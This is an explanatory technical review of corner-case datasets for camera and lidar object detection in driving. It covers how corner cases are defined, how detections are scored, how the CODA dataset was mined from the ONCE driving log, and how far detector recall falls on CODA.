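# Real-world corner-case datasets for camera and lidar object detection in driving

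## What counts as a corner case, and how detection of it is scored

Object detection means finding the objects in a sensor recording and naming the class of each. Automated vehicles rely on it to locate cars, pedestrians and cyclists, usually with cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance and returns a set of 3D points called a point cloud. Developers train a detector on recordings in which people have drawn boxes around objects from a short list of common classes. Roads also contain objects that these lists leave out, such as dogs, fallen cargo, strollers and loose cables. A corner case is a rare object or situation that a driving system must handle but that seldom or never appeared in its training data.

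Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues observed in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) that large datasets contain few corner cases, if any. Researchers have since assembled separate test datasets from real recordings, chiefly CODA (2022), OpenAD (2024), nuScenes OOD (2024) and STU (2025). Results on these datasets are hard to compare directly because the datasets define corner cases differently and require different outputs from a detector. In addition, one common measure, FPR95, has two definitions that can lead to opposite conclusions about the same method.

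### From sensor data to boxes

A camera detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *UADet* (2024) describes the two stages of Faster R-CNN, a widely used design: a region proposal network picks out areas likely to hold an object of any class, and a second stage assigns the class and refines the box. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and directly score a dense set of preset boxes.

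How a detector scores a region affects how it handles an object outside its known classes, such as a stroller. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) groups detectors by how they score regions. For N known classes, Faster R-CNN computes N + 1 probabilities that sum to 1, and the extra one is for "background". RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, has no background class. It scores each known class independently and treats a region as background when all the scores are low. The YOLO family adds an "objectness" score, which its designers meant as the probability that a region holds some known object.

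A lidar detector does the same job on a point cloud. A common design sorts the points into a grid of cells or vertical columns, computes features for each cell and predicts boxes from the resulting map. The boxes are three-dimensional, and *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes each one by location, size and orientation, plus a class label. Points get sparser with distance, so a small object far ahead may return only a few points.

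According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), a detector typically outputs about a thousand predictions per image. That is far too many to use, so users discard those below a confidence cut-off, and many designs also remove near-duplicate boxes. The cut-off is usually the value that gives the best accuracy on a test set of known classes, so rare objects don't affect the choice. A lower cut-off would keep more weak boxes, including some on unknown objects (objects of a class the detector was not trained to name), but it would also let through more false detections.

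Those boxes are weak because of how detectors are trained. A candidate region that overlaps a labelled box enough is treated as an example of that box's class, and every other region is treated as background. The labels have no category for "an object, but not one on the list", so an unlabelled stroller in a training image becomes a negative example, like asphalt or sky. In *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) acknowledged this risk in their own experiments, where they had deleted the labels of unknown classes from images that still showed the objects.

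A detector's response to an unknown object depends on whether the object was absent from the training images or only from the labels. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) distinguishes "known unknowns", which appear unlabelled in the training images and which the detector learns to ignore, from "unknown unknowns", which never appear. For example, a detector trained on a driving log (the stored sensor data of a vehicle on real roads) with many unlabelled dogs learns to ignore dogs, but it has not been trained to either detect or ignore an object that appears in no log.

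### Ignored, or mistaken for something known

Montoya and colleagues name two ways a detector can fail on an unknown object. It may return no box above the cut-off, so the object is missing from the output, or it may return a confident box that mislabels the object as one of the known classes.

Detectors can give unknown objects the wrong class with very high scores. Dhamija and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on the twenty classes of PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and showed it objects outside those classes, such as elephants. It returned "cow" at 0.96 and "horse" at 0.93. The researchers attribute this to the unlimited number of possible classes, since a background class can learn only from the small sample of non-targets in the training images. YOLO's objectness score offers little protection because it is also high for many unknown objects. In detectors with a background class,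 the background probability tends to exceed that of the correct class even for known objects, so evaluators read each class score on its own, and a high background probability does not rule out a "cow" detection.

Missing an object is somewhat worse for a vehicle than misnaming it. A box with the wrong name still marks occupied space, although the name may lead to a wrong forecast of how the object will move. If the detector misses the object entirely, the planner has nothing to avoid unless another part of the system detects it.

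### Three definitions of a corner case

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) proposes defining a corner case as a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft in the camera image may be unpredictable, but it is irrelevant to driving, as is a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the vehicle's path. A strange event that the system can predict does not count either, on the reasoning that the system will then take suitable action.

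Their method is narrower than this definition. It compares each video frame with a frame predicted from the preceding ones, and looks for large errors on relevant objects in relevant places. They counted eight mobile classes as relevant, including persons and bicycles. A crate lying still in the lane belongs to none of these classes, and the authors acknowledge that their segmentation network would force an unknown object into a known class. They left that problem to a future anomaly detector. The method is therefore better suited to a jumping pedestrian, who belongs to a very common class, than to the fallen cargo that is common in later datasets.

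Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) adopted this definition in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* and sorted corner cases into five levels, in order of how hard they should be to detect. At the pixel level, the image itself is faulty because of overexposure or dirt on the windshield. The domain level covers domain shift, where a change of place, weather or time of day alters the data without adding new classes. At the object level, something unfamiliar appears, such as a bear or a person with a walking frame. At the scene level, familiar things appear in unusual places or numbers, such as a fallen tree on the street or a demonstration. Recognizing a scenario-level case requires a sequence of images, as when a person steps out from behind a parked trailer.

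The list is broader than the definition above it, since it includes dirt on a windshield, which is hardly a relevant object in a relevant location. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, still cites the list. The original scheme covers only cameras. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extended it to lidar and radar, and added a "method layer" for cases that arise from model uncertainty or from the distribution of the model's data.

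*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a new observation x with label y as a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. A "semantic" corner case is local, meaning that the label and one patch of the image are new but the image as a whole looks familiar. In a "co-variate" corner case, the labels are known but the whole input looks unfamiliar, for example because of fog.

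Under this definition, whether something is a corner case depends on the training set. Strollers, for example, stop being corner cases once the training set contains enough of them. Schmidt and colleagues use this point to criticize older lists, which count a traffic jam as an anomaly even though the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell for limited conditions operate only in jams. However, the definition doesn't account for danger, so it includes harmless novelties but excludes risky situations that are common in the data, such as overtaking a cyclist.

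| Case | Bolte and colleagues | Breitenstein and colleagues | Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear in the street | Yes in wording, though outside the eight classes | Yes, object level | Yes, if the training data lack bears |
| Person steps out from behind a trailer | Yes | Yes, scenario level | Not from a single image |
| Heavy snow | No, not an object | Yes, domain level | Yes, if the training data lack snow |
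| Traffic jam | Only if a vehicle moves unpredictably | Yes, scene level | No, if the training data include jams |
| Aircraft in the sky | No, irrelevant | Unclear | Yes, if the training data lack aircraft |

Whether detectors also do worse on low-density data has to be tested. Schmidt and colleagues tested three strengths of artificial fog on Cityscapes, a set of urban street images. Their density score was poor at distinguishing the lightest fog from clear weather but very good at distinguishing the heaviest, which lowered one segmentation network's accuracy by about seven points. This supports the definition for weather. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar objects, because Schmidt and colleagues tested those with networks that estimate their own uncertainty and did not measure density directly.

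Datasets of rare objects mostly cover object-level corner cases, and in practice they combine different criteria for what counts as one. CODA, for example, uses both risk to the vehicle and novelty to select objects.

### What a detector must output

Suppose an empty stroller stands in the lane, and strollers are not a known class. A closed-set detector can output only its known classes, so it is correct only if it outputs no detection for the stroller. Four other tasks do have a correct output for the stroller, but that output differs between tasks.

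In out-of-distribution (OOD) object detection, a method must label each box from an ordinary detector as either in-distribution (ID), meaning that the object belongs to a known class, or OOD. The label often comes from a post-hoc OOD score, a number computed from the finished detector's outputs or internal features. The score may reveal the mistake if the detector drew a box around a stroller and named it "bicycle", but a stroller with no box gets no score. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, distinguish OOD methods on this basis, since they reclassify detected objects and do not try to locate more. The same limit applies to recent work such as *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), which applies its test only to objects the detector has predicted.

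Open-set detection requires the detector to draw the missing box around the stroller and label it "unknown", while still naming the known objects correctly. The output has K + 1 classes, K for known objects and one for everything else. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) keeps this single "unknown" category in a new driving benchmark, but requires pixel masks and a stable identity over time instead of boxes.

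Hosoya and colleagues call the general task of detecting unknown objects ill-posed, because nobody can say in advance what counts as an object. It is unclear, for example, whether a tyre counts when it is still on the car. They recommend counting only unknown classes that share a broader category with the known ones, such as new animal species for an animal detector. Ammar and colleagues applied this idea to street scenes in OpenImagesRoad, which has 50 known and 113 unknown classes under several broad categories. Restricting the unknown classes makes scoring clean, but it may remove the cases that matter. To keep only road scenes, Ammar and colleagues also excluded every image with a labelled indoor object, including furniture, so a sofa that has fallen off a truck is unlikely to appear.

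*LexiDet-OVD* (2026) defines an open-vocabulary detector as a function from an image and a text prompt to boxes, scores and text labels. Given the word "stroller", it should return a box labelled "stroller", which is more useful than "unknown", but someone must think of the word first. *OOVDet* (2026) addresses this by adding one class for objects outside the vocabulary, which reintroduces the open-set problem. Open-vocabulary detectors usually learn from web images and captions, where strollers and dogs are common, so they may already have learned objects that would be unknown to a driving detector. Some authors also call text-prompted detectors "open-set", so a paper's title does not reliably show which kind of detector it covers.

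Anomaly segmentation labels each pixel or lidar point as expected or anomalous instead of drawing boxes around objects. It doesn't have to identify a stroller or separate it from a suitcase lying against it. Schmidt and colleagues use the term "anomaly instance segmentation" only for the version that distinguishes individual objects.

### Measures of boxes

Evaluators decide whether a detector has found an object by computing the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true boxes. This is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, or the equivalent ratio of volumes in 3D. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5 with the original, which is a common threshold for a match.

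With matches settled, precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. A lower confidence cut-off tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. Papers usually report the mean over classes, mAP. Since false detections reduce AP, it needs complete labels. A correct box around a traffic cone that no annotator labelled counts as an error, and with rare objects such gaps are hard to avoid.

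Average recall (AR) avoids this problem because it does not count false detections. It is the recall averaged over several IoU thresholds, normally the ten from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Benchmarks cap the number of boxes per image because a detector could otherwise raise its AR by covering the image with boxes.

AR is easy to misread. Suppose a detector finds two of four objects, with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.6. Both boxes count at the thresholds 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, so recall is 0.50. Only the better box counts at the six thresholds from 0.65 to 0.90, so recall is 0.25. Neither counts at 0.95, so recall is zero. AR, the mean over these ten thresholds, is 0.30.

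AR = (3 × 0.50 + 6 × 0.25 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.30

The first detector found half the objects by the usual standard, yet its AR is 0.30. A second detector that finds all four objects, each with IoU 0.6, also gets 0.30 because its recall is 1 at three thresholds and 0 at the other seven. AR alone cannot distinguish missed objects from loosely drawn boxes, even though the second detector is better for a vehicle that has to stop.

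### Measures of separation

OOD scores need other measures, ones that show how well a score separates ID inputs from OOD inputs. *In or Out?* (2023) explains AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the probability that a randomly drawn ID input scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD input, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

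FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single cut-off, set to identify 95% of the "positive" group correctly. It gives the share of the other group wrongly classified as positive, so lower is better. But papers disagree on which group is positive. *In or Out?* treats ID as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when 95% of ID inputs pass. Montoya and colleagues also set their cut-off so that 95% of ID samples pass. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from outside driving, instead sets the cut-off to catch 95% of the anomalies, so its FPR95 is the share of normal data wrongly flagged. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), for medical images, calls OOD the positive class but still applies the 95% to ID data. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that cite one another but switch between the two versions without saying so.

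FPR95 can change greatly depending on whether known (ID) or unknown (OOD) objects are the positive class. Imagine 100 known and 100 unknown objects, where a high score is meant to indicate a known one. Ninety of the unknowns score below every known object, and the other ten score above every known object. With ID as positive, a cut-off that accepts 95 known objects also accepts those ten unknowns, so FPR95 is 10%. With OOD as positive, the cut-off must be above every known object to catch 95 unknowns, so all 100 known objects raise false alarms and FPR95 is 100%. AUROC is 0.90 in both cases.

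Neither AUROC nor FPR95 counts objects the detector misses, because in object detection both are computed only over the boxes it returns. Montoya and colleagues ran a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, a large driving dataset, on the Open Images photographs in the standard OOD benchmark. It returned no box above the cut-off for 59% of them, so the published scores for that split are based on only about 41% of its images. Open-set metrics count missed and misclassified objects directly, but they require ground-truth boxes for the unknown objects.

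## How CODA was mined from a million driving scenes

Searching a large driving log frame by frame for unknown objects would take people years. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *CODA* by using software to narrow the search and then having people check and label what it found. This saved a lot of work but also affected which objects ended up in the dataset.

### Two criteria and three logs

An object counts as a corner case in CODA if it is both risky and novel. It is risky if it blocks, or is about to block, a potential path of the vehicle carrying the camera, which rules out trees and buildings beside the road. It is novel if it belongs to none of the common classes in driving datasets or is an unusual example of one. Li and colleagues took their common classes from SODA10M, a large collection of road images with labels for pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams and tricycles.

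The class list is so short that a traffic cone counts as novel. More than 90% of the objects in CODA belong to novel classes, and traffic equipment such as cones and barriers makes up most of the dataset. CODA also includes dogs and strollers, but some classes have only a few examples. An overall score on CODA therefore mostly reflects how well a detector finds traffic equipment.

CODA has 1,500 scenes, each a single camera image, and 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. The scenes come from three existing driving logs.

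| Source | Scenes | Objects | Classes | How Li and colleagues found candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE (China) | 1,057 | 4,413 | 32 | Automatic search |
| KITTI (Germany) | 309 | 399 | 6 | Existing labels |
| nuScenes (Singapore) | 134 | 1,125 | 17 | Existing labels |

About three quarters of the scenes show clear weather, and 9% were recorded at night. The average number of objects per scene ranges from 1.3 in the KITTI part to 8.4 in the nuScenes part.

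The million scenes come from ONCE, a driving log that Mao, Niu and colleagues (2021) describe in *One Million Scenes for Autonomous Driving*. They recorded it over three months with a 40-beam lidar and seven cameras. A "scene" here is one lidar frame with its camera images, and they kept two frames per second, so a million scenes amount to 144 hours of driving. Successive scenes often show nearly the same view. The log has only 581 continuous sequences, so many of the 1,057 scenes CODA took from ONCE must share a sequence with another one.

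Annotators had labelled only 16,000 of the million scenes, and only for five common classes. Mao and colleagues estimate that a skilled worker can annotate 100 to 200 frames a day, so labelling all million scenes would take one worker at least 5,000 working days. Searching them by hand for rare objects would have been quicker than labelling them fully, but still a very large job.

### From a point cloud to candidate boxes

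Li and colleagues named their search pipeline COPG, for corner-case proposal generation. It takes a point cloud and a camera image, needs no labels, and returns boxes around possible corner cases.

The pipeline starts by removing the ground, since the road surface would otherwise join everything standing on it into one cluster. It finds the ground plane with RANSAC (random sample consensus), an algorithm that fits a shape to noisy data. RANSAC picks a few points at random, fits a plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. After many tries, it keeps the plane with the most points near it. Deleting the points at ground level also removes tin cans and small branches, which Li and colleagues considered insignificant.

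The next step groups the remaining points into objects, using a method Bogoslavskyi developed for mobile robots in *Fast Range Image-Based Segmentation of Sparse 3D Laser Scans for Online Operation*. The method arranges each scan as a range image, in which each row corresponds to a laser beam, each column corresponds to a horizontal direction and each pixel holds a distance. It assigns neighbouring pixels to the same object if they pass a test based on one angle.

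Suppose the sensor is at O and two neighbouring beams, separated by a known angle α, hit the points A and B. A is farther away, at distance d₁, and B is at distance d₂. The test uses the angle β at A, between the beam and the line from A to B:

β = arctan [ d₂ sin α / (d₁ − d₂ cos α) ]

The numerator is the sideways distance from B to the longer beam, and the denominator is the depth gap along that beam. On a surface that faces the sensor, the depth gap is small and β is large. If one beam passes the edge of an object and hits something far behind it, the depth gap is large and β is close to zero. The algorithm joins the points when β exceeds a threshold θ and separates them otherwise.

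For example, if two beams are 0.2° apart and B is 20 metres away, the sideways distance is about 7 centimetres. If A lies 10 centimetres deeper, as it might on the curved back of a car, β is about 35° and the algorithm keeps the points together. If A is on a van five metres behind the car, β is less than 1° and the algorithm separates them. With θ set to 8°, it separates points only when the depth gap exceeds about half a metre. This threshold grows with distance and is about one metre at 40 metres, where a dog standing half a metre in front of a parked car could merge with the car.

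To build an object, the algorithm starts from one pixel, tests its four neighbours, adds those that pass, and repeats the test from each of them until the group stops growing. Bogoslavskyi notes that this breaks up surfaces nearly parallel to the beams, such as a long wall close to the sensor, because β is small there even though the points belong together. Processing a 64-beam scan took 8.6 milliseconds on one core of a laptop processor, so a million scans would take less than two and a half hours.

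COPG then projects the clusters onto the camera image and draws a box around each one, leaving out those that are very small or far away. Most of these boxes surround buildings and vegetation, which COPG cannot recognize from lidar alone. It therefore uses a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of the camera image, and discards a box if too much of it overlaps nine background classes, including road, sidewalk, wall, fence and pole.

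The remaining boxes still include ordinary traffic. To remove it, COPG runs a detector of common classes on the image and discards any box whose IoU with a detection exceeds a set threshold. The detector is a Cascade R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN with a series of refinement stages. It was trained on private data that resemble ONCE and contain millions of scenes. Li and colleagues preferred a detector to ground-truth labels partly because it works on unlabelled logs. Using a detector also keeps the cars and pedestrians it misses, which are the unusual examples of common classes that the novelty criterion is meant to include.

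About 10% of the ONCE scenes still had a candidate box after these steps. Reviewers discarded every scene without a valid corner case. In the remaining scenes, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, assigned a provisional class to each object. Annotators then corrected the classes and boxes and added objects that COPG had missed. Two other annotators checked each annotator's work. Objects that nobody could identify or categorize went into a class named "misc".

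### Labour saved and objects lost

Li and colleagues report that COPG reduced human effort by nearly 90%, which is the share of scenes it removed before review. Reviewers still had to check the remaining 10% of the log, about 100,000 scenes, and they kept 1,057, or roughly one in a hundred.

Stricter thresholds would have left less to review but missed more corner cases. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues reran COPG on the ONCE part of CODA, changing one threshold at a time and using the final human labels as ground truth.

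| Change from the default | Proposed boxes | Scenes with a proposal | AR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (angle 8°, background 0.45, IoU 0.25) | 1,522 | 1,040 | 5.1 |
| Angle threshold 4° | 1,039 | 763 | 3.1 |
| Angle threshold 12° | 1,620 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Angle threshold 16° | 1,652 | 965 | 4.7 |
| Background overlap up to 0.15 | 412 | 308 | 1.1 |
| Background overlap up to 0.30 | 834 | 614 | 2.6 |
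| Background overlap up to 0.60 | 1,834 | 1,055 | 5.6 |
| Background overlap up to 0.75 | 2,315 | 1,056 | 6.1 |
| IoU with common objects up to 0.00 | 834 | 643 | 2.7 |
| IoU with common objects up to 0.50 | 1,660 | 1,041 | 5.2 |

A low angle threshold merges neighbouring objects into one box, which later steps probably discard. A high threshold splits objects into pieces, which adds boxes but makes them fit worse. The best setting was 8°, close to the 10° that Bogoslavskyi found best on other data.

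Background removal has a larger effect. Its strictest setting leaves 749 of the 1,057 scenes with no proposals. Setting the IoU limit to zero has a similar effect because it discards any box that overlaps a detected car or pedestrian, including one around a dog in front of a car. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.50 changes very little.

In the table, a background limit of 0.60 has higher recall than the chosen 0.45 and the same average precision, 2.0%. But the table covers only scenes that reviewers had already accepted, so it leaves out the additional empty scenes that a looser limit would have sent them.

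The same restriction hides a more important loss, the objects in scenes that COPG never proposed. These objects have no labels, so they cannot count as misses. For instance, raising the distance limit from 50 to 100 (presumably metres) added only 26 boxes, but a search with a similar limit had probably chosen the scenes, so the small increase does not show that distant corner cases are rare. To estimate the real loss, people would have to check a random sample of the roughly 900,000 discarded scenes.

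For the same reason, the 1,057 scenes are weak evidence of how common corner cases are. Li and colleagues note that these scenes make up roughly 0.1% of ONCE and take this as a sign that corner cases are rare. The true share could be much higher, since the figure leaves out whatever the search missed.

### What the search selects for

At the default settings, COPG proposes 1,522 boxes in the ONCE part of CODA, where annotators labelled 4,413 objects. A box can match only one object, so at most about a third of the objects could have a matching proposal. Even the loosest setting in the table yields only enough boxes for about half the objects. The actual overlap is smaller, because an average recall of 5.1% means that many proposals fit badly or match nothing. Some of the gap may come from single boxes that cover a whole row of cones or barriers.

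Human annotators therefore produced most of the labelled boxes, while COPG mainly selected the scenes. This limits the bias within a scene, since annotators could add small or distant objects that COPG had missed. But they could do this only if something else in the scene had passed every filter. A scene whose only hazard was a sheet of cardboard lying flat on the road would probably never have reached a reviewer.

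The mining process can miss objects because ground removal takes away flat debris along with the road surface, and because lidar points are sparse at long range. ONCE's lidar spreads 40 beams over 40° of height, so evenly spaced beams would be about 90 centimetres apart at 50 metres. Lidars often space their beams more closely near the horizon, which would narrow this gap, but only one beam, or none, could still hit a low object. Consistent with this explanation, the ONCE part contains no small corner cases of common classes, such as a distant pedestrian whom the detector overlooked. The distance limit matters most at high speed, because a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in less than two seconds, which is too little time to stop.

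Background removal adds a bias of its own. If the segmentation network labels a fallen plank as road, COPG discards the plank as background.

Suppression by a detector instead favours objects that this particular detector overlooks. If the detector draws a box around a horse and labels it a cyclist, COPG discards the horse because it overlaps a "common" object, even though it meets both of CODA's criteria. CODA's ONCE part should therefore contain many objects that detectors ignore and fewer that they misclassify. The ignored objects are arguably more useful for safety, but favouring them means that low recall on CODA partly results from how the dataset was built, at least for detectors that resemble the filter.

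Language researchers have tested this kind of selection under more controlled conditions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four language-understanding test sets and removed the examples that were easy for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 different models. On one test set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on which model was used as the filter, and models that shared the filter's pretrained base did especially badly. The parallel with CODA is loose, because COPG filters only once and people then add many objects by hand.

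CODA's results allow a rough check of this bias, since only the ONCE part went through the detector filter. Every detector that Li and colleagues tested has lower recall on this part than on CODA as a whole. When trained on SODA10M, Cascade R-CNN, the design used in the filter, scores 33% lower on it, compared with 15% lower for Deformable DETR, which has a quite different architecture. Cascade R-CNN also loses more than Deformable DETR with two other training sets. However, this evidence is only suggestive, because Cascade R-CNN's score does not drop on objects of common classes, where the filter should matter most, and the three parts of CODA differ in country, camera and mix of objects.

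The KITTI and nuScenes parts of CODA were not selected with these filters, but they depend on the datasets' original labels. For KITTI, Li and colleagues went through every object in the "misc" category. For nuScenes, they started from labels of uncommon objects. In both datasets, an object that the original annotators had not labelled could not become a candidate.

Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared CODA with other collections and noted that when software proposes the anomalies, what counts as normal depends on the detector's classes. They also mapped where the labelled objects appear in the images. In all three logs, most are at the side of the road and have little to do with the vehicle's path. This suggests that annotators interpreted "potential path" generously and that many of the objects are not immediate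 hazards. These objects may still meet the risk criterion, because a cone at the kerb could block a path the vehicle might take.

### A fairer test on KITTI

COPG was not used to choose the 309 KITTI scenes, so they are a fairer test of how much it misses. Li and colleagues treated COPG as a detector and measured its recall on these scenes, which contain only medium and large objects.

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, COPG found 44.9% of the large objects and 23.8% of the medium ones, while Faster R-CNN found 8.3% and 6.7%. Two anomaly-detection methods found 21.8% and 17.7% of the large objects. At a looser threshold of 0.3, COPG's recall rose to 63.9% for large objects and 39.6% for medium ones. Many of its boxes are therefore in roughly the right place but poorly drawn, which matters little if a person will redraw them.

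COPG is clearly better than these alternatives at finding candidates, but even at the looser threshold it missed more than a third of the large objects and about 60% of the medium ones. These figures are the best available indication of what it may have missed in ONCE, though they do not transfer directly. A scene with several rare objects gives COPG several chances to flag it, but clustering is probably easier in KITTI, whose lidar has 64 beams to ONCE's 40. The test is also small, with 399 objects in six classes, and recall ignores false proposals.

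### The 2022 extension and what is available

While the paper was under review, Li and colleagues added 8,711 scenes with more than 28,000 new corner cases. These and the original 1,057 ONCE scenes form a second dataset, CODA2022. According to CODA's *Data Usage* page, CODA2022 has 9,768 images and 80,180 labelled objects in 43 classes, divided equally into a validation set and a test set. The validation set covers 29 of the classes, and the other 14 appear only in the test set to simulate a vehicle meeting new kinds of object after deployment.

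Most of the new images come from SODA10M, which supplies 4,167 of the 4,884 validation images by Bogdoll and colleagues' count. Han, Liang and colleagues (2021) collected them for *SODA10M* from taxi drivers in 32 Chinese cities, who used phones or dashboard cameras. The images have no matching lidar data, so COPG's clustering step cannot run on them. Bogdoll and colleagues report that CODA2022 instead used automatic labels from FILIP, a model that matches images with text much as CLIP does, followed by manual work. This avoids the blind spots of lidar but may favour objects that FILIP recognizes. Objects in the SODA10M part also appear more often near the centre of the image, so more of them may lie in the vehicle's path. Results on the original CODA and on CODA2022 are therefore not interchangeable.

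CODA2022 also has different labelling rules. It adds buses to the common classes and labels every common object, even if it is not a corner case. It labels novel objects only if they obstruct or could obstruct the road. A detector therefore loses precision when it correctly draws a box around a harmless novel object beside the road.

The problem affected the 2022 challenge at SSLAD, a workshop on autonomous driving, which ranked entries by the sum of four measures. Two measured recall regardless of class, one for all labelled objects and one for corner cases. The other two were average precision on common classes and average precision over all objects regardless of class. A detector that found more harmless novel objects could lose points on the last measure. Entries could also gain points by detecting ordinary cars and pedestrians better. The challenge covered only 2D detection, as its organizers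 later noted in *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). By then, Chen, Li and colleagues had added written descriptions and driving advice to all 9,768 images in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024).

Anyone can now download the original annotations and both halves of CODA2022 under a non-commercial licence. The CODA project released the test annotations in February 2024, so later models may have trained on them. The download includes the ONCE and SODA10M images, but only annotations and a list of scenes for KITTI and nuScenes, so users must get those images from the original datasets. All the boxes are two-dimensional, even where lidar data exist, so a lidar detector's 3D boxes cannot be scored on CODA unless someone first labels the objects in the point clouds.

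## What detectors and language models find on CODA

In 2022, the best driving detector that Li and colleagues tested on CODA reached an average recall of 12.8%. A newer system scores about three times as high. Average recall depends partly on where the images come from, how tightly a detector draws its boxes and how many boxes it returns, so neither figure is a simple count of missed objects.

### The 2022 experiment

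Li and colleagues ran detectors on CODA's original 1,500 scenes without further training. Each detector had been trained on one driving dataset, either SODA10M, BDD100K or the Waymo Open Dataset. The detectors included RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a transformer that outputs a set of boxes directly instead of adjusting preset ones. All but one of the designs used ResNet-50 as the underlying image network.

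The three training sets label different classes, so the researchers defined four scores that would suit every detector:

- ORIGIN is the detector's score on test or validation images from its own training dataset.
- COMMON covers the CODA objects that belong to SODA10M's six classes, with cars, trucks, trams and tricycles merged into "vehicle".
- NOVEL covers all other CODA objects, whatever their class.
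- CORNER covers every labelled CODA object and ignores the class name on the box.

The main result is CORNER, which counts a box around a barrier as correct even if the detector labels it a truck. Li and colleagues argue that a vehicle has to detect an obstacle before it needs to know what the obstacle is.

Some detectors were trained on classes that count as NOVEL. BDD100K has labels for traffic signs, buses and bicycles, which are not on SODA10M's list, so a detector trained on BDD100K can score on NOVEL with classes it was trained on. Waymo uses a single class for all vehicles, and Li and colleagues count the Waymo detectors' "vehicle" boxes towards both COMMON and NOVEL, which they acknowledge may favour those detectors. The closed-set detectors trained on SODA10M have no NOVEL score because every class they can output is common.

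All four groups use average recall (AR) as the main measure. The original CODA labels only corner cases, so average precision would penalise a detector for finding the ordinary cars in a scene. AR avoids this penalty, but it doesn't measure how often a detector reports obstacles that aren't there, which could make a car brake needlessly.

### How far recall falls

The table gives a selection of the results, all in per cent.

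| Detector and training set | ORIGIN AR | CORNER AR | Relative loss | CORNER recall at IoU 0.5 | CORNER AR, ten boxes | COMMON AR | NOVEL AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 77 | 25.2 | 5.4 | 28.7 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, SODA10M | 46.9 | 6.8 | 86 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 23.9 | – |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 84 | 15.5 | 5.5 | 27.2 | – |
| Deformable DETR, SODA10M | 49.4 | 7.2 | 85 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 34.6 | – |
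| ORE, SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 86 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 68 | 23.2 | 4.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN, BDD100K | 41.4 | 10.4 | 75 | 18.5 | 4.5 | 25.7 | 6.9 |
| Deformable DETR, BDD100K | 42.3 | 9.0 | 79 | 22.2 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 7.0 |
| RetinaNet, Waymo | 47.7 | 8.4 | 82 | 15.6 | 5.1 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN with Swin, Waymo | 49.0 | 5.4 | 89 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 21.8 | 4.3 |

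The "30%-50%" drop from ORIGIN to CORNER that Li and colleagues describe is in percentage points. Recall for Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M falls from 51.6% to 8.3%, a loss of 43.3 points, or 84% of its original recall. Even RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, the best performer, loses 68%.

ORIGIN and CORNER differ slightly because standard AR averages over classes, while CORNER pools all objects. Region proposal networks allow a cleaner comparison, since they ignore classes on both datasets. Faster R-CNN's proposal network, trained on SODA10M, falls from 59.7% to 8.1%, a relative loss of 86%, so the change of measure cannot explain the drop.

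### Separating the causes

The COMMON results help separate the effect of new classes from that of other differences between the datasets. Cascade R-CNN was trained on SODA10M to detect pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, yet its recall on these classes falls from 51.6% to 27.2% on CODA, and to 8.3% when the novel objects are included. By this rough division, 24 of the 43 points lost are due to differences other than new classes. For RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, the figure is 13 of 28.

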